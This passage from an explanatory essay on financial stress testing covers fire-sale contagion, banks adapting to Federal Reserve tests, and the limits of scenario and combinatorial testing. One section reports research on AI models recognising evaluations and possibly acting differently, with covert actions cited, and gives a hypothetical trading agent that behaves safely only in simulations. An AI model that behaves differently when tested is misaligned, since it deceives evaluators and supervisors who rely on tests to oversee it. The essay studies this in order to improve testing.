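Cont and Schaanning compared the two rules on data from European banks and obtained substantially different losses. Leverage targeting produced larger sales than their own rule, especially after small shocks, but understated how fast sales accelerate as the shock grows. They accept some evidence that large institutions keep their leverage fairly stable over the medium term, but doubt that a bank would insist on its target during a crisis, when selling is expensive. Two earlier studies, one of European banks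 and one of American banks, had used targeting and found potentially large exposures to fire sales.

With their own rule, Cont and Schaanning found that forced sales accounted for more than 35% of total losses in stress scenarios, adding more than half to the direct losses. The sales cost between 20% and 40% of the banks' combined capital. They began to spread losses widely once the initial shock passed a critical size, which corresponded to large but not extreme falls in asset values. Pekárek (2022), in *Simulace „systémového“ rizika v důsledku náhlých výprodejů aktiv*, combined parts of this model with parts of one by Duarte and Eisenbach. He applied the combined model to the results of the European Banking Authority's (EBA) 2018 stress test and found that fire sales raised total losses by 69%.

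Cont and Schaanning found that a stress test that leaves out these sales can reproduce the total loss by using a larger initial shock, but not the distribution of that loss among the banks. Many European banks turned out to be exposed to assets they did not own, such as mortgages in countries where they made no loans. If mortgage losses force a foreign bank to sell government bonds, for instance, every other owner of those bonds loses money. A test of one bank's own portfolio would not reveal this exposure, however severe the scenario.

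### Several reactions at once

In both fire-sale models, the only response to a loss is to sell. In Farmer and colleagues' model of Europe, banks can also stop lending to one another, withdraw loans from hedge funds and use their cash. Losses spread through defaults on loans between banks, falling prices of shared assets, withdrawn funding and demands for more collateral. The model applies the losses from the EBA's 2018 test to 42 large banks and lets them react, whereas the test itself assumes that banks do not change their balance sheets.

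Each bank must keep capital of at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer. In the standard settings, it starts to act once it has used half of the buffer. A bank with a buffer of 4%, for example, acts when its capital falls below 6.5% and tries to get back to 7.5%. If it faces several demands at once, it meets its contracts first, then restores this capital ratio, then its leverage, then its stock of cash and easily sold assets. The model can also include investment funds, whose investors withdraw money in proportion to the funds' losses. A fund that runs out of cash sells the same proportion of each of its assets.

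Farmer and colleagues measured the average share of banks that failed in a *systemic event*, a simulation in which at least 5% of the banks failed. With half of the EBA's shock, no bank failed in the conventional test. When the banks could react, the average share was about 90% if the authorities let failed banks collapse in disorder, and about 10% if each failed bank closed without harming the others. The real outcome would lie between the two. With disorderly failures, the average share was still about half at a quarter of the EBA's shock.

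The four routes of contagion reinforced one another. In one experiment with larger buffers, defaults on loans between banks alone caused about 20% of the banks to fail, and none of the other three routes caused any failures by itself. With all four operating, about 80% failed. A tester who examined each route separately and added up the results would have expected only about 20% to fail.

These percentages are not forecasts, and Farmer and colleagues present their conclusions as qualitative. They did not know who had lent to whom, so they drew the links at random 100 times for each setting. They also assumed that lenders recover nothing from a failed bank, that a bank which loses funding cannot find new lenders, and that nobody buys when prices fall. These assumptions all tend to make the modelled outcomes more severe.

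Farmer and colleagues found that in some settings a larger initial shock led to fewer failures, which shows how much depends on the response rules. In the model, a bank that fails at once takes no action, whereas a bank that barely survives sells assets and withdraws loans, which harms the others. They point out that a real shock would take time, so the banks that were going to fail would also try to save themselves. A tester who chose only the largest shock, to be cautious, could therefore get a more reassuring answer than with a milder one.

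### What the modeller still decides

Each of these models uses response rules fixed before the simulation starts. The banks in the model of Europe all follow the same rules but act differently because their balance sheets differ. Farmer and colleagues leave out central bank purchases and rescues, as well as strategic behaviour, in which a bank acts on what it expects others to do. Their software lets a user add other reactions, and they varied many of their assumptions to see whether the main findings held. A known change in behaviour is therefore not a serious obstacle, because a user can add it to the model.

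The difficulty comes when nobody knows the new rule. Suppose C in the three-bank example manages its loans with an AI system that has learned to recall money from any bank whose cash falls below a third of its debts. B has 3 in cash and 10 in debts, which is just below that level, so C recalls its loan and B fails. A modeller who knew the rule could add it to the model in one line, but one who assumed that C waits until Friday would find no losses.

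Some of the fixed rules come from contracts and regulations, so they would still apply to AI systems. An AI system that runs a fund has to meet a demand for collateral just as a human manager does, and a bank below its minimum capital is likely to be closed whoever makes its decisions. The models are therefore more reliable after a limit has been breached, when few choices remain, than before. In the table above, a bank that expects others to hit their limits has a reason to sell after a 1% fall, before prices drop further, but under the rule based on limits it would sell nothing.

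The models also fix the pace of events. Each step in the model of Europe represents a day to a few days, and a bank gets one round of decisions per step. An AI system that could recall loans within minutes would act many times in that period. Upper accepted the assumption that banks do not react, but only for events that are unforeseen and over very quickly. Fewer events meet those conditions when participants can react faster.

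Despite his criticism, Upper thought the simulations were useful for identifying banks that could bring down others. In his work on German data, some banks regularly appeared as threats to others however he specified the model. A supervisor can watch such banks more closely without trusting any particular estimate of the damage. But none of the simulations he reviewed gave banks more than rudimentary behaviour, so agreement among them is weak evidence about which firms would become dangerous if lenders learned to withdraw early.

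## Participants who adapt to the test

Even a tester who knows every participant's rule may get the wrong answer, because participants can change their rules once they know how the test works. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly as the Lucas critique and Goodhart's law.

### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas objected to how governments compared economic policies. Their advisers predicted the effects of a new policy using statistical models of how households and firms had behaved in the past. But households and firms choose their behaviour partly in response to policy, so a new policy may change the behaviour on which the prediction is based.

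The ten portfolio managers all sell after a fall of 5%. If a supervisor announces that trading will stop for the day whenever the price has fallen by 8%, managers who fear being locked in may start selling after a fall of 4%, without meaning to mislead anybody. If all ten do, a tester who adds the trading halt to the model but keeps the old thresholds will find that a 4.5% shock causes no sales, when all ten managers would sell.

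Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart stated in 1974, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. Danielsson and Uthemann present it as the Lucas critique applied to regulation. The two ideas overlap, but the Lucas critique concerns predictions that fail when behaviour changes with policy, while Goodhart's law concerns measures that stop tracking what they used to track when people have a reason to influence the measure.

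The Lucas critique implies that when participants know a test's scenario, response rules estimated before the test existed may be out of date. Goodhart's law implies that a pass is weaker evidence when money depends on it than when only researchers are interested in it.

Response rules are hard to estimate because calm periods reveal little about them. In his keynote speech *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Danielsson (2023) argued that private firms maximise profits on 999 days out of 1,000 and try to survive on the remaining one. He considers strategic responses to regulation usually manageable when supervising individual firms, but a serious problem for rules meant to protect the whole system.

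### Ten managers who know the shock

Suppose a supervisor tests the ten managers together, always with a 5% shock, and lets them continue trading if the final fall is no more than 10%. The managers know this and can respond in several ways:

| Managers' response | Result of the 5% test | Result of a 6% shock |
|---|---|---|
| None (all thresholds stay at 5%) | 25% | 26% |
| All thresholds move to 6% | 5% | 26% |
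| All thresholds move to 6%, and each manager doubles its holding | 5% | 46% |
| Thresholds spread out from 5% to 32%, three points apart | 7% | 10% |

Moving every threshold to 6% helps somewhat, because shocks from 5% to just under 6% no longer cause sales. A 6% shock ends in a 26% fall whether or not the managers adapt. The main change is that the supervisor now sees a pass instead of a 25% fall that it could have acted on.

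In the third row, the managers treat the pass as a reason to hold more. Each sale then moves the price by 4 points instead of 2, so the system is more dangerous even though its test result improved. Only the managers in the last row have fixed the weakness. A supervisor who looks only at the 5% test would not see this, and would even rank them slightly below the managers in the middle two rows.

### What American banks have done

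The Federal Reserve's annual test of large American banks offers the best evidence of adaptation, because a lot of money depends on it. The test projects each bank's capital through nine quarters of a severe recession. Since 2020, the projected fall in capital has helped determine the bank's *stress capital buffer*, the extra capital it must hold. According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the projections come from 21 component models, many of which rely on relationships in historical data. These models are therefore exposed to the Lucas critique, which holds that such relationships can change when people respond to a new policy. The test also assumes that each bank's balance sheet stays the same during the recession, so that no bank can pass by planning to cut its lending.

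The results of the Federal Reserve's bank stress tests became easy to predict within a few years. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala compared the projected losses of banks that took part in both the 2013 and 2014 tests and found an almost perfect correlation. Losses under the different scenarios of the 2014 test were also highly correlated. This does not prove that banks exploited the test, since a bank's loans change slowly and a consistent test should give similar results for similar loans. But a bank could estimate its next result from its last one, and supervisors learned little from the extra scenarios. Glasserman and Tangirala suggested using more varied scenarios.

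There is more direct evidence that banks adjust their accounts. *An examination of bank behavior around Federal Reserve stress tests* (Cornett, Minnick and colleagues, 2020) found that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks did in the quarter on which the test was based, and that the improvement reversed in the following quarters. Such a temporary change makes a bank look safer in the test than it is for the rest of the year.

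Some banks also adapted to the scenario itself by buying "macro hedges" in the late 2010s, according to Barr (2025) in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*. These short-term contracts would pay out in a deep recession much like the one in the test. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, the banks would have had to keep renewing them at rapidly rising prices. Barr says supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

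He tells this story as a warning against publishing the Federal Reserve's models, but the full models were secret at the time and banks found the hedges anyway. They only needed to know that the test would involve a deep recession, which anybody could guess from earlier years. Keeping the models secret may therefore make a bank's adaptation less precise without preventing it.

### When secrecy helps

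Secrecy can also discourage banks from doing useful things. Suppose a bank is considering a new kind of loan. It would earn 1 if the supervisor's model treats the loan leniently and lose 3 if the model treats it harshly, and it thinks the two are equally likely. While the model is secret, the bank would expect to lose 1 on average by lending, so it does not lend. If the supervisor publishes the model, the bank lends when the model treats the loan leniently.

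Publication helps a borrower if the loan is sound, but it shows the bank where to take risks cheaply if the loan is dangerous and the model underrates the danger. Whether to publish depends on which case is more common.

Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, show formally that keeping the regulator's model secret deters banks from exploiting it but may also deter socially desirable investment. When the regulator can choose the pass mark, secrecy is worse than disclosing the model if the regulator is sufficiently uncertain about the bank's characteristics.

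A published stress-test model gives all banks the same reasons to buy the same assets. If the model understates the risk of one type of bond, every bank can hold more of it without needing more capital. If the bond's price then falls, the banks may all have to sell at the same time, as in models of forced sales. The Federal Reserve's test would not reveal this risk because, as Barr (2025) points out in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, it leaves out the contagion that would occur if several large banks came under stress at once. Each bank would pass, even though the test had helped create the conditions for an interaction failure.

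### The Federal Reserve's decision to publish

In December 2024, associations of American banks sued the Federal Reserve over the secrecy of parts of its test. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the full models, including their equations and coefficients, and to invite public comment each year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. In the Federal Reserve staff memo *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability of the Board's stress*, Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025) suggest counting a change as material if it could move any tested bank's projected capital ratio by 20 basis points or more, or the average bank's by 10.

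The staff expected that outsiders could find mistakes in the models, banks could plan their capital better, investors could judge each bank's risks more accurately, and the public could see that the test was fair. But according to the memo, publication could also lead to a "model monoculture", and the comment process could delay changes to the models while risks build up in areas that the test treats mildly.

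Barr voted against the proposal because of these drawbacks. He expects banks to object to whatever raises their requirements and stay silent about whatever lowers them, so that repeated rounds of comment would weaken the test. He also thinks banks will invest less in their own risk management if they can simply tailor their decisions to the Federal Reserve's models. He cites as a precedent the supervisory tests of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant American mortgage companies, which became formulaic before the 2007–08 crisis and missed the growing risks.

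For the first round of comments, the Federal Reserve proposed its 2026 scenarios in October 2025 but planned to test the banks' positions at the end of December. In *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Governor Lisa Cook (2026) noted that some banks could reshuffle their securities in between, which she compared to letting them change their answers after seeing the exam. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve adopted scenarios much like the proposed ones and left the banks' existing buffers in place until 2027, which removed most of the incentive to reshuffle that year. Barr, another governor, dissented from the freeze because it left requirements based on outdated information about the banks' risks.

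For later years, the proposal would test the positions that banks held on 30 September and publish the scenarios around 15 October, so that a bank could not rearrange its balance sheet for a particular scenario. A bank could still use what it knows all year round, which includes the models and the published guides for building scenarios. Under the proposed guides, the dollar rises by about 15% against the euro in the recession scenario, and the Federal Reserve may adjust that figure by 10 percentage points either way. A bank would therefore know long beforehand that the scenario will contain a rising dollar.

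The Federal Reserve finalized the changes on 30 September 2026 by a vote of 6 to 1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste* reports that the final rules largely follow the proposals, and that Barr again objected that the test would lose its credibility. From 2028 the Federal Reserve will average each bank's two most recent results. Together with the other changes, this should roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements. Because of the averaging, a weakness that first appears in one year's test will initially have only half its effect on the bank's buffer.

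However, under the final rules, banks with large trading businesses will also face two sudden market shocks each year instead of one, and only the larger loss will count. A bank that has protected itself against only one shock gains little. But if it learns both shocks in advance, it can prepare for both and remain exposed to a third.

### AI systems that recognise a test

Banks adapt to tests they expect, but an AI model may adapt even to an unannounced test if something in the situation suggests that it is not real. Suppose the ten managers run on a language model that holds the asset whenever its inputs look like a simulation, and otherwise sells after a 5% fall. In a simulation, the price then falls no further than the initial shock, while a real 5% shock ends in a 25% fall. Keeping the size of the shock secret does not help, because the model holds in any apparent simulation, however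 large the shock.

There is good evidence that models can often tell tests from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the chance that a random test example is rated as more test-like than a random real one. Both humans and models did better on transcripts of an AI agent carrying out a task than on transcripts of conversations, which is a problem for testing trading or operational agents.

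Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and the developer OpenAI published an experiment in which they trained OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini not to take *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information from the user. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, awareness of a test lowered the rate of covert actions and unawareness raised it, so they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

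The problem has since made some tests hard to interpret. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that Apollo had examined an early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6 and found no serious misbehaviour. But the model often mentioned being tested, so Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's real tendencies without many more experiments.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested four advanced models as coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed case of sabotage. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 suggested unprompted that it might be in a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but both could distinguish tests from real use when asked. A model that does not mention a test may therefore still be able to recognise one.

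In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) cites evidence that some AI models behave differently in testing than in real life, and asks what central banks would do if models became harder to evaluate. She also says that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

None of these experiments measured trading, so they do not show that an AI portfolio manager would hold in a simulated crash and sell in a real one. Many trading programs could not do so. A program with a fixed threshold applies the same rule in both, and one that learned only from prices can react to a simulation only if the simulated prices differ from real ones. The concern applies mainly to agents built on language models, which read news, messages and instructions that may look artificial. It may be greatest for operational agents, such as those that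 run a bank's payments or computer systems, because a test copy of these systems often has invented customers and no history.

Interaction failures are even harder to test for when agents share a model. If ten firms use the same model, all ten agents are likely to recognise the same clue that they are being tested and change their behaviour together, so a test of the whole group would be no more reliable than a test of one agent.

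### Repairs, surprises and tests of the real system

Some adaptation to a test is intended. A bank that responds by raising capital becomes safer, even in recessions the testers did not consider. In 2009 the first American test of this kind found that 10 of 19 large institutions needed more capital, $75 billion in all, and nine of the ten raised it from private investors within six months. Large banks have since raised their main capital ratio from roughly 5% to 12% or more, and Barr directly credits the tests with part of this increase.

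A repair, unlike a trick, still works when the shock is a little different. Extra capital meets this standard, as do staggered thresholds, which limit the fall to 10% when the shock rises to 6%. Moving all thresholds to 6% fails at that shock, and a macro hedge fails if the recession outlasts the contract. Supervisors can check for this with little extra work by running a few similar scenarios that they have not announced.

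Testers can also draw the scenario at random. If the shock is equally likely to be any whole number from 1% to 10%, managers with thresholds of 6% will fail half the time and have a 1 in 32 chance of passing five annual tests in a row. Managers with thresholds of 10% will fail one test in ten and have a 59% chance of passing all five. Random scenarios discourage narrow adaptation but can take a long time to reveal a weakness near the edge of the range.

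Unpredictable scenarios are hard to justify when the test result sets a legal requirement, since banks can reasonably object to a random penalty. Barr proposes separating the test from the capital rules and setting the buffers by ordinary regulation. Supervisors could then use several scenarios and change them freely, and banks would have less to gain from a good result. This addresses Goodhart's law directly, though Barr acknowledges that capital requirements would fit each bank less well. Cook also favours exploratory scenarios with no direct effect on requirements, and the Bank of England's system-wide exercise already works this way.

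A supervisor who tests the managers' deployed programs does not need to estimate their thresholds or trust what their owners say about them, and a change of rule shows up in the next test. This is an advantage over testing people, whose decisions nobody can copy and run again. But the result applies only to the version tested. A firm may update its program the following week, and a program that learns may change without any update.

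A manager's trading program may behave differently in the test than in the market. A supervisor could check by replaying days on which the price really fell and comparing each manager's decisions in the simulation with those it made at the time. A manager that sold after a real 3% fall but holds when the same fall is simulated is responding to the test. The check can cover only falls that have happened since the manager began trading, but the supervisor most needs to know how managers would respond to larger ones.

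## How many interaction scenarios exist and what finite testing can show

Even if participants never adapted to tests, a tester would still have to choose which situations to try. Critics of predefined scenarios argue that participants can interact in more ways than anyone can list. Counting the possible interactions supports this argument, but a tester does not always need to try them all.

### Counting the combinations

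Fifty AI systems form 1,225 pairs and 2,118,760 groups of five. If each test took an hour and tests ran nonstop, one at a time, testing every pair would take about seven weeks, and testing every group of five would take about 242 years.

The number of combinations grows even faster when firms can choose among AI models. If each of twenty firms picks one of five models, there are 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, combinations. A computer that checked a million per second would need about three years to check them all. If the firms also act one at a time and the order matters, each combination has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and the same computer would need about 7 × 10¹⁸ years.

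However, a single run with all fifty systems includes every pair and every group of five, though each in only one possible situation. A tester can also find a failure that occurs in many combinations by trying only a few. The difficulty of finding a failure therefore depends less on the total number of combinations than on how many factors must coincide to cause it and what share of combinations fail.

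### Covering every small group of factors

Software testers have the same problem with settings. A device with 20 inputs that can each take 10 values has 10²⁰ possible combinations. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined how many conditions must coincide before software fails, comparing 329 error reports from a large data system under development at NASA with earlier studies. Of 109 medical device recalls, 97% involved faults that a test of every pair of settings could have detected, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, no failure needed more than six. According to *Our Research Program*, a web page of NIST, the American standards institute that employed Kuhn, later work on thousands of failure reports found the same limit of six in all or nearly all cases.

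If no failure needs more than four settings to coincide, it is enough to run a set of tests, called a *covering array*, in which every combination of four settings appears at least once. The device has 48,450,000 such combinations, but each test fixes all 20 inputs and so covers 4,845 of them. At least 10,000 tests are therefore needed, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 would be enough in practice.

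The following covering array is for three firms that each use AI model A or B:

| Test | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | B | B |
| 3 | B | A | B |
| 4 | B | B | A |

If three firms each use one of two models, four tests can cover every pair of models for any two firms, while a full check takes eight. The saving in tests grows with the number of factors. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* shows an array of 13 tests that covers every combination of values for any three of ten factors, each with two possible values. A full check would take 1,024 tests.

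The table leaves out the case in which all three firms use B, so all four tests will pass if only that case causes a crash. Herding can produce failures of this kind. Suppose each of the ten portfolio managers has a threshold of either 5% or 32%, the shock is 5%, and the supervisor tolerates a final fall of up to 20%. The fall exceeds 20% only if at least eight managers have the lower threshold, and a covering array for combinations of three need not include such a test. A tester can easily add a test in which all the managers are alike, but only if they already suspect herding.

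Failure records may also make faults look simpler than they are. Only 109 of the 342 device recalls contained enough information to count the conditions, and a failure that needs eight conditions is harder to reproduce and describe than one that needs two. Kuhn and colleagues also cite tests of the Remote Agent, software that planned a NASA spacecraft's operations without human help. Testing all pairs of inputs found more than 80% of the bugs in two categories of planning error, but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

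Covering arrays suit configurations, such as which firm runs which model, because the tester can set each factor before the test starts. They are less suited to histories of moves and counter-moves. If two trading agents each buy, sell or hold at 20 successive moments, there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ possible histories. The tester cannot choose among them, because the tester sets only the starting conditions and the agents produce the rest by reacting to each other. Kuhn and colleagues warn that their approach may be less effective for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. One of their examples is the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, in which a complex series of events locked up critical processes.

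### What a clean record proves

Another approach is to draw situations at random and count the failures. If a system fails each test with probability *p*, independently of the others, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with *n* passes. For small *p*, this rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 300 passes in a row, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million passes.

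The rule does not depend on how many situations are possible. If the twenty firms cause a crash whenever at least ten of them use the same model, about 1.3% of the 9.5 × 10¹³ combinations lead to a crash, and 230 random combinations have a 95% chance of including at least one of these. If a crash required 15 firms to share a model, only about one combination in 1.1 million would lead to a crash, and the tester would need about 3.3 million draws for the same chance. Random testing can therefore find common failures in an enormous space, but not rare ones.

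A flight-critical aircraft component must usually have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take three billion such flights without a failure, or about 3.4 million years of operation. Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing cannot establish such low failure rates. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that Littlewood and Strigini took a similar view in 1993 of software that must almost never fail, and that the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises the difficulty. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels of reliability that one can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

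A market crash can be much more common than that and still be too rare to rule out this way. Showing with 95% confidence that crashes happen less than once in 50 years would take 150 years without one, all under present conditions.

A run of passed tests is also weak evidence of how long the run will continue. If a tester initially considers every failure rate equally likely, then after 1,000 passes in a row, the chance that the next 1,000 tests all pass is only about 50%.

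The 3/*n* rule also requires tests drawn from the conditions of real use, which for a group of AI agents include the other agents. After a large firm changes its model, the earlier passes no longer reflect current market conditions, and the tester may have to restart the count from zero.

Testing each system alone and multiplying the failure rates does not avoid the need for many joint tests. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 runs, they fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli showed that experiments cannot justify this assumption at very low failure rates, even for separately written programs. Checking the one-in-a-million rate directly would take about three million joint tests.

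### When the worst shock is hard to find

A tester could try to calculate the worst shock instead of drawing shocks at random. *Sensitivity and Computational Complexity in Financial Networks* (Hemenway and Khanna, 2015) studies this problem in a simple model where institutions own outside assets and shares in one another, and an institution whose value drops below a threshold suffers an extra loss. A regulator who knows the whole network and which prices will fall can quickly calculate the number of failures. But the paper proves that, even in this simple model, finding the largest possible number of failures is NP-hard if the regulator knows only that prices may fall by a certain amount in total.

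*Credit Freezes, Equilibrium Multiplicity, and Optimal Bailouts in Financial Networks* (2020) explains that no known method solves every case of such a problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size (for instance, with the square of the number of banks), and that many believe none exists. In some cases, the known exact methods need too many calculations to be practical.

Hemenway and Khanna's proof uses a network with two rows of banks. Each bank in the upper row owns one asset and fails if the price of that asset drops slightly. Each bank in the lower row owns stakes in several upper-row banks and fails only if a given number of those banks fail. Suppose there are 100 assets, the shock can hit 20 of them, and a lower-row bank fails when 20 of the banks it partly owns have failed. The worst shock hits the 20 upper-row banks with the most lower-row owners in common. Calculating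 the damage from one choice of 20 is easy, but there are about 5.4 × 10²⁰ choices. A fast method for finding the worst shock in every such network would solve an NP-hard problem about graphs. Under a further assumption from complexity theory, no fast method can give even a rough estimate of the worst damage for every such network.

However, the result concerns possible shocks, regardless of how likely they are. Hemenway and Khanna accept that a tester with an accurate probability model of prices may be able to estimate the likely number of failures. The tester could still miss a small, improbable shock that would cause far more failures.

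In their model, a regulator can at least calculate the effect of a known shock. That calculation can also become hard once banks hold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a third party fails to pay its debts. The difficulty comes from *naked* swaps, which pay their holders more than the holders would lose on their loans to the third party if it failed.

Suppose bank A owes an outsider 10, bank B owes A 10, and neither has any cash. B holds a swap from a safe firm that pays 30 times the unpaid share of A's debt. Bankruptcy destroys half of a failed bank's assets. If A pays in full, the swap pays nothing, so B cannot pay A, and A cannot pay in full. If A fails, it pays less than half of its debt, so the swap pays more than 15. B then pays its 10, and A has enough to pay in full, so no set of payments is consistent. With ordinary debts, a bank's failure can only reduce what others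 can pay, so Eisenberg and Noe's procedure can find a consistent set of payments round by round.

Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston (2017) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps* that deciding whether a network with such swaps has a consistent set of payments is NP-hard, as is deciding whether a particular bank may fail. If bankruptcy destroys nothing, a consistent set always exists, but finding even an approximate one is hard in a similar sense. Without naked swaps, a simple procedure quickly finds an approximate solution, taking at most 10,000 rounds for 100 banks and an error of 0.01 in the share of its debts that each bank pays.

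Approximation helps only if the tester accepts large errors. *Improved Hardness Results for the Clearing Problem in Financial Networks* (Dohn, Hansen and Klinkby, 2024) proves that the problem remains hard at an error of about 0.10. *Approximate clearing in financial networks with credit default swaps* (Čertík, 2026) raises that figure to about 0.25, using somewhat different definitions of an approximate answer, and gives a fast method for errors above about 0.28. Errors that large may make it impossible to distinguish a bank that pays nearly all it owes from one that pays three quarters.

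These proofs cover only worst cases, so they do not show that a particular real network is intractable. Schuldenzucker and colleagues cite stress tests covering 123 and 144 banks, far too many for a tester to try every possible set of failed banks. But they point out that real networks may differ from their hard examples, for instance by having few naked swaps, and that general-purpose optimisation software can work well in practice. They also doubt that their results apply to models in which contracts fall due at different times.

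*Worst-Case Contagion in Financial Networks* (Calafiore, Della Rossa and Proskurnikov, 2026) calculates the worst loss from any price movement up to a given size. The method is exact for small networks and gives guaranteed upper and lower bounds for larger ones. A supervisor may not need more than an upper bound if it is low enough. Useful answers are therefore possible for a banking system of realistic size, even though the hardness results rule out a general guarantee of finding the exact worst case. These models assume that banks follow fixed payment rules, so a precise answer covers only part of what AI traders might do.

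### Searching for the conditions of failure

The strongest reply to the argument from numbers is *exploratory modelling*. In 1993 Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, proposed running a model many times under different assumptions to see what follows from each, even when nobody knows which assumptions are right. Many analysts instead want a model accurate enough to stand in for the real system and predict its behaviour. In 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes applied exploratory modelling to long-term policy. They looked for policies that do acceptably well across a wide range of futures, instead of the best policy for the most likely future.

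The method starts with a policy and a definition of failure. The analyst chooses ranges for the uncertain factors, draws many combinations from them and runs the model on each. In *scenario discovery*, which Benjamin Bryant and Lempert described in 2010, an algorithm then searches the results for a simple description of the cases where the policy fails. A good description uses few factors and includes most of the failures but few successes.

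Suppose, for example, that an unknown number of the ten managers, from 0 to 10, have a threshold of 5% and the rest have one of 32%. The shock can be any whole number from 1% to 10%. That gives 110 cases, few enough to run them all. If a final fall of more than 10% counts as failure, 54 cases fail. A search for a simple rule would find "a shock of at least 5% and at least three managers with the low threshold". All 48 cases that fit this rule fail, and only six failures lie outside it.

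The dangerous scenario came out of the results, so the tester did not have to guess it in advance. The supervisor can also act on the rule, for example by checking how many managers have low thresholds, without knowing how likely a 5% shock is. This answers the premise about listing interactions well, because random draws can include combinations that nobody thought of.

However, they can combine only the factors and reactions that the modeller has included. The 3/*n* rule also still applies. If the failing cases make up 3 in 10,000 of the sampled space, 10,000 runs have a 5% chance of missing them all. A guided search can do better, but the computation needed for each run still matters. With a simple formula, 10,000 runs take almost no time, but with a simulation of 50 LLM agents that each make 100 decisions, they would require 50 million decisions. The short rules also work best when a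 few factors dominate. If failure depends on the exact order of the agents' moves, there may be no short rule that covers most of the failures.

### When the possibilities shrink

Some systems have far fewer distinct situations than a raw count suggests. If the twenty firms are alike in size and holdings, only the number of firms using each model matters. The 9.5 × 10¹³ combinations then reduce to 10,626, and a tester can run them all. The reduction is smaller if a few firms are much larger than the rest. With one dominant firm and 19 similar ones, there are 44,275 combinations (five choices for the large firm times 8,855 for the others), which is still manageable.

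Having few channels of interaction helps in the same way. The ten managers affect one another only through the price, so a tester who knows their thresholds and the effect of each sale does not need to examine any pair separately. Farmer and colleagues' model of European banks has four routes of contagion, so a tester can try all 16 combinations of switching them on or off.

In some models, one calculation can cover every shock up to a certain size. Calafiore and colleagues' *default-resilience margin* is the largest price movement that cannot cause any bank to default on another. For each bank, they calculate the money left after it has paid all its debts, assuming that every other bank pays too. They divide this by the bank's loss from the worst price movement of one unit, and the smallest result is the margin. Suppose bank 1 has 6 left and loses 3 per unit, while bank 2 has 10 left and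 loses 2. The results are 2 and 5, so the margin is 2. No combination of price movements of up to 2 units each can cause a default in the model, so the tester does not have to try any of them. The guarantee fails if banks also react to the price movements, for instance by selling assets or recalling loans.

In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend designing life-critical systems to be easier to analyse, with few interacting components and simple interactions between them. A financial market has no single designer, but an exchange or a supervisor can control some of the interactions, for example by requiring AI agents to trade only through a central order book. If the agents can also message one another in ordinary language, the tester no longer has a short list of channels to check.

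## Whether flash crashes could have been anticipated

Markets have already had the kind of failure that is so hard to find among all these combinations. In a flash crash, prices collapse within minutes and largely recover soon afterwards. The best-known example hit American share markets on 6 May 2010. On 15 October 2014, US government bond prices moved similarly but in the opposite direction, shooting up and then falling back. The stock market crash of October 1987 and the losses of computer-driven hedge funds in August 2007 were slower, but they belong with these episodes because participants' own selling also caused much of the damage.

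Anticipating a flash crash could mean describing its mechanism beforehand, seeing the dangerous conditions, or predicting the date. Stress testers don't need the date, because a test only supposes that a shock happens. But they need to know the mechanism to have a reason to build the test, and to see the conditions to set its starting positions.

### October 1987

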